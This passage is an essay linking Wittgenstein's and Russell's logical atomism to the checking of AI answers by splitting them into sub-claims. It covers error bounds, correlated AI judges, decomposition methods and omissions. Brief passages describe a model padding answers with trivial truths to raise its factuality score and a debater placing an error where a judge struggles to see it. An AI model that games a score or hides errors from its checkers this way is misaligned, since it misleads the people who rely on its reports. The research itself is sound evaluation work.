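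Historians also disagree about whether colours changed Wittgenstein's mind. The usual account is that they did, but Lugg (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Colour Exclusion*, argues that Wittgenstein's work in early 1929 on mathematics and the geometry of the visual field convinced him that numbers belong in elementary propositions, and that he then had to revise his account of colour to match. Lugg reads the passage about particles as a comparison, not an analysis of colour. If so, Ramsey was objecting to an analysis that Wittgenstein had not given. Lugg also points out that in the 1929 paper Wittgenstein rejects two crude analyses of degree and then assumes that no better one exists. Wittgenstein knew that velocity and momentum also come in degrees, and he is unlikely to have overlooked this when he wrote the *Tractatus*. Young's coding supports Lugg on one point, since it shows that Wittgenstein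 had not ruled out every analysis. On either account, Wittgenstein came to accept elementary propositions that exclude one another.

### Three kinds of independence

Colour exclusion concerns logical independence, but people who check AI answers usually have something else in mind when they call the parts independent. Three conditions are easy to confuse:

- Two claims are logically independent if every combination of truth and falsity is possible for them.
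- Two claims are probabilistically independent if learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is then the product of their separate probabilities.
- Two checks have independent errors if a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other neither more nor less likely.

Suppose an AI-written biography gives a year and a place of birth. The two claims are logically independent, since either could be right without the other, but they are probably not statistically independent. If the model has confused two people with the same name, both claims are likely to be wrong. If the judge looks up both claims in an encyclopedia article about the wrong person with that name, the judge's errors will also be correlated.

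Claims that are logically dependent can also be checked with unrelated mistakes. "The ball is red" and "the ball is blue" exclude each other, but if two people each check one of the claims, in separate rooms and from separate photographs, their mistakes may be unrelated.

### Adding up the uncertainties

The lower limit of 70% on the probability that all six sub-claims about the knee are right did not assume that they are independent. It comes from a general bound that the philosopher Ernest Adams made central to his work on probability and logic.

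The uncertainty of a claim A is the probability that it is false, u(A) = 1 − P(A). Suppose a conclusion C follows logically from premises A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ.

1. If all the premises are true, C is true. So whenever C is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The uncertainty of C is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Adding them counts the cases where two happen together twice, which can only make the total too high.
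4. Therefore u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

This derivation does not assume that the premises are independent in any of the three senses. The bound gives the worst case, so dependence between the premises cannot produce a worse result.

Let an answer have 50 sub-claims, each with a 1% chance of being false even though a judge has passed it. The probability that the answer contains at least one false sub-claim is at most 50%. It reaches 50% only if no two sub-claims can be false together. If the sub-claims are probabilistically independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If they are always false together, because all of them depend on one source for instance, it is only 1%. The same calculation with other numbers gives:

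| Sub-claims | Chance that each is false | Worst case | If independent | If always false together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the worst case and the independent case are almost the same. When the total uncertainty is small enough for the answer to be worth trusting, a supervisor who cannot establish independence loses very little by adding the uncertainties. The number of parts matters much more. To keep the total at 5%, a judge of 50 sub-claims must reduce the error on each to 0.1%, and a judge of 500 must reduce it to 0.01%. Some debate protocols avoid this demand by admitting only arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the parts, a condition called stability.

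The bound can also include doubt about the composition step. The claim that the parts, if all true, establish the whole counts as one more premise, so a 3% chance that it is false adds three percentage points to the bound.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in her book, but admits in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, because if every statement in the book is true, the book contains no mistakes.

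Adams's bound shows how an author can get into this position without reasoning badly. If a book contains 500 statements, each with a 1% chance of being false, the bound no longer limits the chance that at least one is false, because the individual chances add up to 500%. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The author can therefore be 99% sure of each statement and more than 99% sure that at least one is wrong. This depends on the errors being at least partly independent. An author who thought the statements were either all true or all false would have no reason to write such a preface.

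The paradox affects any procedure that turns probabilities into verdicts of "pass" and "fail". Suppose a judge passes each of an answer's 50 sub-claims because each is at least 99% likely to be true, and a supervisor then passes the answer because every part passed. The supervisor is treating the 50 verdicts as certain, although the answer may be only 50% likely to be free of error. The supervisor can avoid this mistake by keeping the probabilities and adding the uncertainties, or by setting a stricter threshold for each part when the answer has more parts.

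### Claims that count more than once

Dependence between parts distorts the score when a method counts the true parts. If a ball is red and an AI answer calls it blue, the answer makes one claim about the ball's colour, and that claim is false. But calling the ball blue also implies that it is coloured, not green and not yellow. If the splitter lists all four as separate sub-claims, three are true and the answer scores 75%.

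Wittgenstein's ruler explains where the extra points come from. A wrong reading on a scale is still right about most of the marks it rules out. On a scale of ten colours, "the ball is blue" implies that the ball is coloured and that it is none of the nine other colours. If the ball is actually red, only one of these ten implied claims is false, "the ball is not red". Counting "the ball is blue" as well, the answer scores nine out of eleven, or 82%. A finer scale would bring the score closer to 100% without making the answer any better.

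A rule that requires every part to be true avoids this problem. Since "the ball is blue" implies "the ball is not green", joining the two with "and" adds nothing. One false part is enough for the answer to fail. Adams's bound also remains valid but becomes too pessimistic. "The ball is coloured" can only be false if "the ball is blue" is false, so adding its uncertainty counts the same doubt twice. A supervisor can leave out any sub-claim that follows from another.

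Removing those sub-claims would also correct the score, but it would not make the remaining ones independent. Two wrong dates that come from mistaking one person for another do not imply each other, and they still count as two errors. Whether they should depends partly on what the score is for. Counting two errors suits a reader who wants to know how many sentences to correct, while a developer who wants to know how often the model mixes up two people would count one. Wanner and colleagues based a claim-splitting method on logical atomism but dropped the requirement of independence.

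### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding uncertainties is safe when every part has to be right, but independence matters when several checks are supposed to back each other up, as when three AI judges rule on the same sub-claim and the majority decides. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.64% of claims. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong on 8%, and the second judge adds nothing.

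Measurements with AI judges show a lot of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language problems. In two of the sets, the judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles the task of a FActScore judge, which decides whether a passage supports a sub-claim. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

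To summarise how far the judges' errors coincide, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and the formula gives n. A correlation of 1 means that the judges always make the same mistakes, and the formula gives 1. On the main set of problems ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the formula never rises above 1 ÷ ρ, which here is about 2.6.

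The majority was right on 72.0% of those problems, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 problems, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. On the other two sets, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

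These figures probably overstate the problem for plain factual claims. Kohli drew a third of the problems from those on which human annotators disagreed most, where a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But the same test on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, also gave a result equivalent to two independent judges.

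Newer and better models share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels of AI judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models, each with two different prompts, provided about as much as 3.75 independent judges on the same pairs, although individually they were right only 63% of the time.

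If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, rather than the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. A supervisor who assumes independence will therefore put error rates that are too low into Adams's bound. If two such judges check each of 50 sub-claims, the supervisor would calculate at most a 32% chance that both are wrong about the same sub-claim somewhere in the answer. With the measured correlation, the sum is over 200%, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound holds however the sub-claims depend on each other, but it requires an accurate error rate for each one, which agreement between judges does not provide.

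The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping, and found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel. Hossain and colleagues found that, among leading models, choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference. The correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07.

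Mixing strong and weak judges therefore makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. On RewardBench, a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs that tested safety, where each of the leading models was much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers, and using the results to choose the voting rule.

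Ignoring shared errors can also mislead researchers about which AI system is better. In one set of comparisons, a statistical test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time. When the test counted each pair of answers once, however many judges had voted on it, the figure fell to 52%.

All these studies measure whether different judges make the same mistake about one item. When a single model judges all the leaves of an answer, we also need to know whether its mistakes on different leaves tend to occur together. If they do, the worst-case bound would still hold, but an answer would be more likely to have either no missed errors or several.

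### Many small checks or one large one

Splitting a check into parts gives the judge easier tasks, but also more chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when splitting is worthwhile. In their procedure, a person questions an AI model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough passes. For each check, q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes the check with a probability of at most 1 − c(1 − q).

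The checks do not have to be independent, but both limits must hold whatever happened in the earlier rounds. The chance of passing two checks is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second given that the first was passed, and the same rule extends to longer series. The limits can therefore be multiplied even if one round influences the next. Step checking relies on the same rule.

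Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the multiplication of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To check the whole result at once, a person multiplies the matrices again. For a small check, the person picks a random list of numbers, multiplies it by the claimed result, and compares this with what the two original matrices give. That takes far less work and exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Both approaches had the same total budget of effort. The aim was to accept a false result at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time:

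| Method | False result accepted, at most | True result accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, although they also reject more true results. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for how mentally demanding each task is and had no human participants. If the large check is half as demanding as they assumed, its figures become 3.4% and 96.6%, and it meets both targets too.

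Each small check in this example tests the entire result, which is an unusual advantage. Checks of separate parts are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If a schedule breaks one requirement and the organiser checks one at random, the chance of finding the fault is 1%. An organiser who gets 90% of checks right would need more than 300 random checks to pass in a row to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Checking each requirement once would take only 100 checks, but this organiser would still miss a single fault up to 10% of the time.

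Smaller questions also do not help a judge who lacks the knowledge to answer them. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues that did not use the formal checks, one AI model defended an answer and a weaker one accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge, it accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

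## Whether there is one right way to split a claim

How finely someone splits an answer affects how many checks it needs and how hard each one is. In sections 39 to 64 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein attacked his earlier view that every proposition has one final analysis, ending in simples. He argues that "simple" has no meaning until somebody settles what counts as a part, and people with different purposes settle it differently.

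### The sword, the chair and the chessboard

Wittgenstein starts with the reasoning that made simples look necessary. If someone breaks the sword Excalibur into pieces, it no longer exists, but "Excalibur has a sharp blade" still makes sense. If a name got its meaning from the thing it stands for, the sentence would now contain a meaningless word. So "Excalibur" cannot be a real name, and analysis must replace it with names of things that cannot be broken into parts.

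Wittgenstein replies that a name can have a meaning without standing for something indestructible, and that to think otherwise confuses the name's meaning with its bearer. When Mr. N. N. dies, the bearer dies, but the name keeps its meaning. Otherwise "Mr. N. N. is dead" would make no sense.

Wittgenstein then asks what the simple parts of a chair are: the bits of wood, the molecules or the atoms? A carpenter and a chemist would answer differently, and neither would be wrong. Even a chessboard, which seems obviously to consist of 32 white and 32 black squares, could also be said to consist of the colours black and white and a pattern of squares. Similarly, a length of 2 centimetres could consist of two lengths of 1 centimetre, or of 3 centimetres in one direction and 1 centimetre back. When a philosopher asks what the parts of a thing are, with no purpose in view, Wittgenstein answers, "That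 depends on what you understand by 'composite'", which he calls a rejection of the question.

He also invents a small language that does work as the atomist imagines. Its words are R, G, W and B, for red, green, white and black squares, and a sentence lists the colours of a grid in order. "RRBGGGRWW" describes this grid:

| R | R | B |
|---|---|---|
| G | G | G |
| R | W | W |

The coloured squares are the natural simples here. But in other circumstances Wittgenstein would call a single square composite, because it consists of two rectangles, or of a colour and a shape. He does not know whether to say that the figure has four elements or nine, since it has four colours and nine squares. He asks whether it matters, as long as nobody misunderstands.

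### The broom

Chairs and grids are things, but logical atomism was about propositions. Wittgenstein's example of a proposition is "My broom is in the corner". One could replace it with three statements: the stick is in the corner, the brush is in the corner, and the stick fits into the brush. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had written down a general recipe for such replacements in 1914. If a thing consists of a and b in the relation R, then

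F(the thing) ≡ F(a) ∧ F(b) ∧ aRb

The recipe works when F is "is in the corner", but it fails for "weighs exactly four pounds", because a four-pound broom does not have a four-pound stick and a four-pound brush. So how to divide a sentence about the broom depends on what the sentence says about it as well as on the broom's parts.

Even where the recipe works, Wittgenstein doubts that the longer version brings out what the speaker really meant. People who say that the broom is in the corner usually aren't thinking of the stick or the brush. Someone who heard "Bring me the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" would wonder why the speaker didn't just ask for the broom.

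The longer version can also lose something. Wittgenstein imagines people who have one word for a half-red, half-green rectangle and another for a half-green, half-white one, but no words for the single colours. He compares these combinations to the French tricolour, whose arrangement of colours has a character of its own. A language with words for single colours would be related to theirs, but he sees no reason to call it the analysed form of their language.

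### Logical and chemical analysis

In a lecture on 25 November 1932, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein said that in the *Tractatus* he had made the mistake of "confusing logical analysis with chemical analysis". A chemist can discover what an unknown substance contains because it has a composition before anyone tests it. His example was "something is F", which he had analysed as "a is F, or b is F, or c is F", and so on. He had assumed that this stood for one definite list, although he could not yet say which. But he had never fully specified how to analyse a sentence, or what an analysis has to preserve, so he had no grounds for thinking there was a definite list to discover.

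### The atomist's reply

Wittgenstein imagines an opponent replying that the order to bring the broom means the same as the order to bring the stick and brush, so the second must be an analysis of the first. He agrees that the two orders mean the same, in the sense that they achieve the same thing, but denies that this makes the second more fundamental.

An atomist can also argue that the many ways of dividing a chair prove nothing about propositions, and that the argument from the *Tractatus* still holds. According to that argument, analysis has to stop because definitions cannot go on for ever.

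This is a good argument that every analysis stops somewhere, but not that they all stop in the same place. In the language of the grid, explanations stop at single-coloured squares, and in the language of two-coloured rectangles they stop at the rectangles. They also need not stop at something indestructible. Wittgenstein points out that they can stop at a sample, such as the standard metre in Paris, which people use to measure.

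Equivalent analyses are true in the same cases, so the reply is right about that much. If "the broom is in the corner" is true exactly when all three statements about the stick and brush are true, nobody can consistently accept the sentence and reject one of the statements.

### One error, four scores

A supervisor who only wants to know whether an answer contains an error needs no more than this agreement about truth. Suppose an AI model describes the grid above as RRBGGGRWR, calling the last square red when it is white. There are several ways to split its description:

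| One sub-claim for | Sub-claims | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Each colour, saying which squares have it | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Each row | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Each square | 9 | 1 | 89% |

All four splits contain a false sub-claim. If the sub-claims together imply the whole answer, a false answer must have at least one false sub-claim. And if the answer implies each sub-claim, any false sub-claim means the answer is false. A supervisor can therefore find errors without a uniquely correct split, although some splits make an error much easier for the judge to see.

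The same description scores anywhere from 0% to 89% depending on how it is split, so scores from different splits are not comparable.

The person who chooses the split can also raise the score. Wittgenstein noted that a square may consist of two rectangles. If someone splits each of the eight squares that the model got right into two rectangles, and leaves the ninth whole, 16 of the 17 sub-claims are true, or 94%.

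### A splitting method based on Russell

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of split matters in practice. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models, all from 2023 or earlier, and split each one in several ways.

One of the methods, their own, combines Russell's atomic facts with an idea from work building on the philosopher Donald Davidson, that events are things which can have properties and stand in relations. In "Nash earned a degree in 1948", for example, the year belongs to the event of earning. They split 21 example sentences this way by hand and had a language model imitate them. They found Wittgenstein's theory harder to put into practice. They dropped his independence requirement, which avoided the colour-exclusion problem, and required only that each sub-claim be something the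 original sentence claims.

This method produced an average of 42.3 sub-claims per biography that the original sentences supported. FActScore's prompt produced about 32, and that of another system, WiCE, produced 20.0. Even the Russell-based method did not come close to a final analysis. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none of the methods split the date into day, month and year, or the place into city and state.

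The factuality scores changed with the splitting method. The average score for the same texts was between 33.0% and 35.3% with six methods, but 24.1% with a seventh, PredPatt, which works from a sentence's grammar. Some of PredPatt's sub-claims were faulty, such as "Rights are civil", which came from a mention of civil rights.

Differences of two or three points matter because the differences between models are also small. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT under each of the six methods. But someone who compared GPT-4's score under the Russell-based split (51.1%) with ChatGPT's under FActScore's (52.2%) would wrongly rank ChatGPT higher. Under PredPatt, ChatGPT scored higher even with the same split for both models, and it still did after Wanner and colleagues removed the sub-claims that the original sentences did not support.

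Wanner and colleagues favoured the method that produced the most supported sub-claims. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could raise this number by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim. Huang wants sub-claims to cover the whole original, follow from it and not overlap. The last requirement brings back a weak form of independence, in which no sub-claim may imply another.

To get training examples, Huang had a language model keep splitting Wikipedia summaries until no claim would split any further. This provides a usable test for when an analysis is finished, which the *Tractatus* lacked. But the result depends on the model and the prompt, and Huang discarded 3 of the 183 summaries because the model had not finished after ten rounds.

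In practice, people and models often split ordinary sentences in similar ways. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, and the claims were worded very similarly. Where the numbers differed, ChatGPT usually split more finely.

Occasional mistakes in splitting may not matter much either. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the score by an average of 0.07 in the affected cases and 0.006 over all 120. But these corrections repaired individual splits within one method, which is a much smaller change than switching to a method that splits twice as finely.

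### The size that suits the judge

If no split is correct in itself, a developer can choose whichever one leads to the most accurate verdicts, but finding it has been difficult. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, while costing two to four times as much. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) examined why some studies had found gains and others losses. They found that splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones, because the sub-claims are simpler.

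Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, showed that the best size for a claim depends on the judge. They built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured each judge's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Llama 3 8B, with passages to consult, was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

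They then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the judge's confidence rose. For claims from the search engine Perplexity that contained two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. For claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy generally did not. When the judge had passages to consult for ChatGPT claims with four facts, it was more confident with the trained splitter than with any of four existing methods, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the others. Lu and colleagues think these claims were too hard for the judge.

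Splitting claims more finely can make the judge less accurate. Lu and colleagues also tested the Russell-based method on claims that already contained only one fact. With passages to consult, the judge correctly assessed 45% of ChatGPT's claims and 24% of Perplexity's, compared with 56% to 80% under the other methods. A claim passed only if all its parts did, so the extra parts probably gave the judge more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. *CREDENCE* (2026) addresses this over-splitting with formal limits on how a claim may be divided, instead of a learned rule.

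Splitting too little causes the opposite mistake. Magomere and colleagues examined their system's errors and found that it sometimes failed to split a statement that had several parts. The judge then accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of those parts.

The best split also depends on the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting clearly helped a model judge the rumours when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole rumour, splitting did not help and often did harm. The same was true of two other collections of claims. Wrong verdicts on sub-claims did less damage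 when the model judging them had abstained than when it had confidently chosen the wrong answer. These results may explain some of the earlier disagreement, since researchers who split the claim but not the evidence give the model more to read without making its task easier.

*ElementCheck* draws a graph of the people, places and things that a sentence connects. It splits the sentence if the graph falls into separate pieces or if two items in it are more than three links apart, and otherwise judges the sentence whole. Wang and colleagues, who built the system, compared it with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, using accuracy figures that give each type of verdict equal weight. The two were about equally accurate at telling supported sentences from unsupported ones (73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore). When the judge also had to separate contradicted sentences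 from those that lacked evidence, ElementCheck did better, at 57.1% against 51.8%.

Its rule for choosing which sentences to split made little difference. In a test where 37% of sentences received the closer check, using the graph to choose them gave an accuracy of 66.1%. Choosing them by length, by the number of things they mention or at random gave between 65.1% and 65.7%. So splitting only some sentences can work well, but there is little evidence that the graph identifies the ones that need it.

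### Who chooses the split

The writer of an answer can influence how it is split even when someone else does the splitting. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for a biography of Joe Biden and writes "Biden is a human" ten times. If the splitter treats each repetition as a new sub-claim, this text can get a perfect score. *Core* proposes counting only sub-claims that are informative and differ from one another. Without such a filter, a developer who trains a model to raise its factuality score may teach it to pad its answers with obvious truths.

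If an answer fails whenever any part is false, padding it with true claims gains nothing. But someone defending a false answer can still divide it so that the error falls in a part the judge finds hard to assess. In recursive debate, the debater who makes a claim also chooses how to divide it.

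## What a list of checked parts leaves out

An answer can mislead its reader even if it has been split perfectly and an infallible judge has passed every part, because it may omit something important or draw a conclusion that does not follow. Russell ran into the problem of omission in 1918, when he tried to draw up an inventory of the world's facts. Lewis Carroll had written about the step from premises to conclusion in 1895.

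### "These are all the men there are"

Logic books used to recommend a method called complete induction. To prove that all men are mortal, one goes through them: A is a man and mortal, B is a man and mortal, and so on to the last. Russell objected that this works only for someone who knows when the list is finished. If the list has three men on it, a, b and c, the argument needs two kinds of premise:

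- a is mortal, b is mortal, and c is mortal.
- Every man is a, b or c.

We can't infer that all men are mortal from the mortality of a, b and c without the further premise that every man is a, b or c. If there were a fourth man who lived for ever, the statements about a, b and c would all be true and "all men are mortal" would be false. But the further premise is itself a general claim. Russell concluded that nobody can infer a general truth from particular truths alone, however many they have. Anyone who knows general truths must therefore know at least one without having inferred it.

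In practice, he thought, people take such claims for granted on weak grounds. Someone counting the people in a room assumes that they can see everyone, although there may be people under the tables. Census officials assume that a proper search has found everyone. Observation cannot prove either assumption, because nobody can observe that there is nothing beyond what they observe.

This is why Russell counted the completeness of a list of facts as a further fact, just as objective as the facts on the list. He admitted that he did not know the right analysis of such general facts.

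### Negative facts

Anyone who makes a general claim denies that something exists. To say that all men are mortal is to deny that there is an immortal man, and to say that a list is complete is to deny that there is another item. Russell therefore had to explain what feature of the world makes a denial true. He told a class at Harvard that there are negative facts, such as the fact that Socrates is not alive, and the claim "nearly produced a riot".

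One of his listeners, Raphael Demos, published an alternative in 1917. He took "this chalk is not red" to mean that some true proposition, such as that the chalk is white, is incompatible with its being red. Russell replied that incompatibility would then have to be a fact too, which is hardly simpler than accepting negative facts. Incompatibility also holds between propositions, which Russell did not count among the things in the world. Demos's account has another difficulty if elementary propositions are independent, as the *Tractatus* says, because then no elementary proposition excludes another.

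Russell's other example was "There is not a hippopotamus in this room". Restating this as "every part of the room contains something that is not a hippopotamus" still uses "every" and "not", the two words that needed explaining. He asked his audience not to be dogmatic about whether negative facts exist, and said only that he was inclined to think they do.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong tried to account for all negative truths with general facts, without negative facts. Suppose some roses are red, a metre tall and in a white vase, and that a complete list of such positive facts about them does not include their being blue. These facts, together with the general fact that there are no other positive facts about the roses, make it true that the roses are not blue. The argument in *General truths* (Armstrong, 2009) starts from Russell's defence of general facts.

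Armstrong's totality facts are only partly negative, since they include the positive facts they limit. Raimondi (2023), in *Something Negative about Totality Facts*, grants this but argues that they are still no more acceptable than fully negative facts. Defenders of totality facts say these facts make a difference to what happens. For example, a person who touches a wire carrying 100 milliamperes may be burned and survive because the current is 100 milliamperes and no more. Raimondi replies that if making a difference is enough to make a fact acceptable, then absences are acceptable too, since a plant can die from a lack of water.

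Another option needs fewer kinds of fact. Oaklander (2005) reports in *Negative facts* that Wittgenstein was reluctant to let "not" stand for an element of a fact. Oaklander and a colleague have suggested that a denial is true simply because the corresponding positive fact is missing. On this view, its absence is not a further fact.

Someone checking a list can leave open whether completeness is a fact of its own or only the absence of further items. In either case, ten true statements do not imply that there is no eleventh.

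### Everyone in the room has a hat

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein treated "everything is F" as a series of statements joined by "and", without adding that the series was complete. In his lecture of 25 November 1932, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from G. E. Moore's notes, he called this wrong but "not as absurd as it looks". His example was "Everybody in this room has a hat". This obviously means more than that Ursell has a hat, Richards has a hat and so on, because one has to add that these are the only people in the room.

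He said he had known this when he wrote the *Tractatus*, but had thought that the simple objects were a special case with no such clause to add. He did not explain why. The encyclopedia suggests that the names in a complete analysis would already show which objects there are, so trying to say "a, b and c are the only things" would produce nonsense.

By 1932 Wittgenstein had found a different mistake in his account. He had treated "and so on" as if it always abbreviated a list that someone could write out, even when the list was infinite. The dots in "1 + 2 + … + 10" do abbreviate such a list, because they replace seven numbers, but those in "½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …" do not, because the series has no last term. When mathematicians say that this infinite sum is 1, they mean that the running total comes as close to 1 as anyone likes. Wittgenstein described his mistake as "muddling up a sum with the limit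 of a sum".

A claim about infinitely many cases needs more than a list of cases and a statement that the list is complete, because nobody can finish the list. A tester can run a program on a million inputs and see no crashes, but proving that it won't crash on inputs of any length requires an argument that also covers the untested inputs.

### The eleventh risk

Suppose a hospital wants to let an AI model answer patients' messages, and asks another model for a risk assessment. The assessment correctly describes ten ways the system could harm a patient, but does not mention that the system recommends adult doses when parents ask about small children. FActScore's formula would give the assessment ten out of ten, and a stricter rule that fails any answer with a false part would also pass it.

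Evaluators measure omissions with recall, the share of the items an answer should contain that it does contain. Here recall is 10 out of 11, or 91%. But only someone who already knows about the eleventh risk can calculate this. Evaluators usually compare an answer with a reference list and have to assume that the list is complete, as Russell's census officials assume that they have found everyone. SAFE's target number of facts does not need a reference list, but ten trivial risks count as much toward the target as ten serious ones.

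Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, solved this problem by fixing the reference list in advance. They took 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories about contested public issues. GPT-5 split the background of each into atomic facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone understood or judged the issue. Each AI agent in a group then received some of the facts and a starting position, and the agents discussed the issue for three rounds. A fact counted as surviving in the group if at least one agent's latest statement still contained it.

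Before the discussion, the groups stated almost all the critical facts. After three rounds, they had lost between 22% and 72% of them, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. Groups using GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, always lost more than half, while groups using Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. Much of the loss came from the discussion. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts when they went through three rounds without interacting, and 68% when every agent read all the others' messages. The agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific details.

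Agents may stop repeating a fact that they still take into account, and any summary leaves something out. Wan and colleagues leave separating useful compression from harmful loss to future work. Their labels are also imperfect, because GPT-5's choice of critical facts matched human judgement only about 77% of the time.

But they did test whether the surviving facts still gave a fair picture. GPT-5 rated the facts that at least one agent still mentioned as misleading in 31% of the moral disputes after one round and in 65% after three. For the news stories, the figures were 34% and 58%. All of these facts came from the original background, so a judge who checked them against it one at a time would have had no reason to reject any.

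The loss may also affect the groups' conclusions. In another test, Wan and colleagues chose clear-cut moral cases that a single model had answered correctly when it had all the facts. The groups got 19% of these wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the groups could not do better than the single model on cases it had already got right.

None of the simple remedies worked well. Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but few extra facts. A group that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that variety helps. But groups of only Gemini 3 or only Qwen 3.5 kept more than 60%, so the mixed group may have done better because it contained better models. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems could keep a shared record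 of the evidence, or check which facts remain before the agents settle on a conclusion.

### Letting an opponent choose the case

Another remedy is to give someone the job of finding what is missing. Logicians have a way of explaining "all" and "some" that assigns this job to an opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested in 1898 that the difference between "every" and "some" lies in who chooses the object. Jaakko Hintikka later turned the idea into a game between two players, whose moves depend on the form of the claim:

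| Claim | Move | What they argue about next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The challenger picks A or B | The part picked |
| A or B | The defender picks A or B | The part picked |
| Everything is F | The challenger names an object | Whether that object is F |
| Something is F | The defender names an object | Whether that object is F |
| Not A | The players swap roles | A |

When the claim is "for every risk there is a measure that controls it", the challenger names a risk and the defender names a measure. The judge then only has to decide whether that measure controls that risk.

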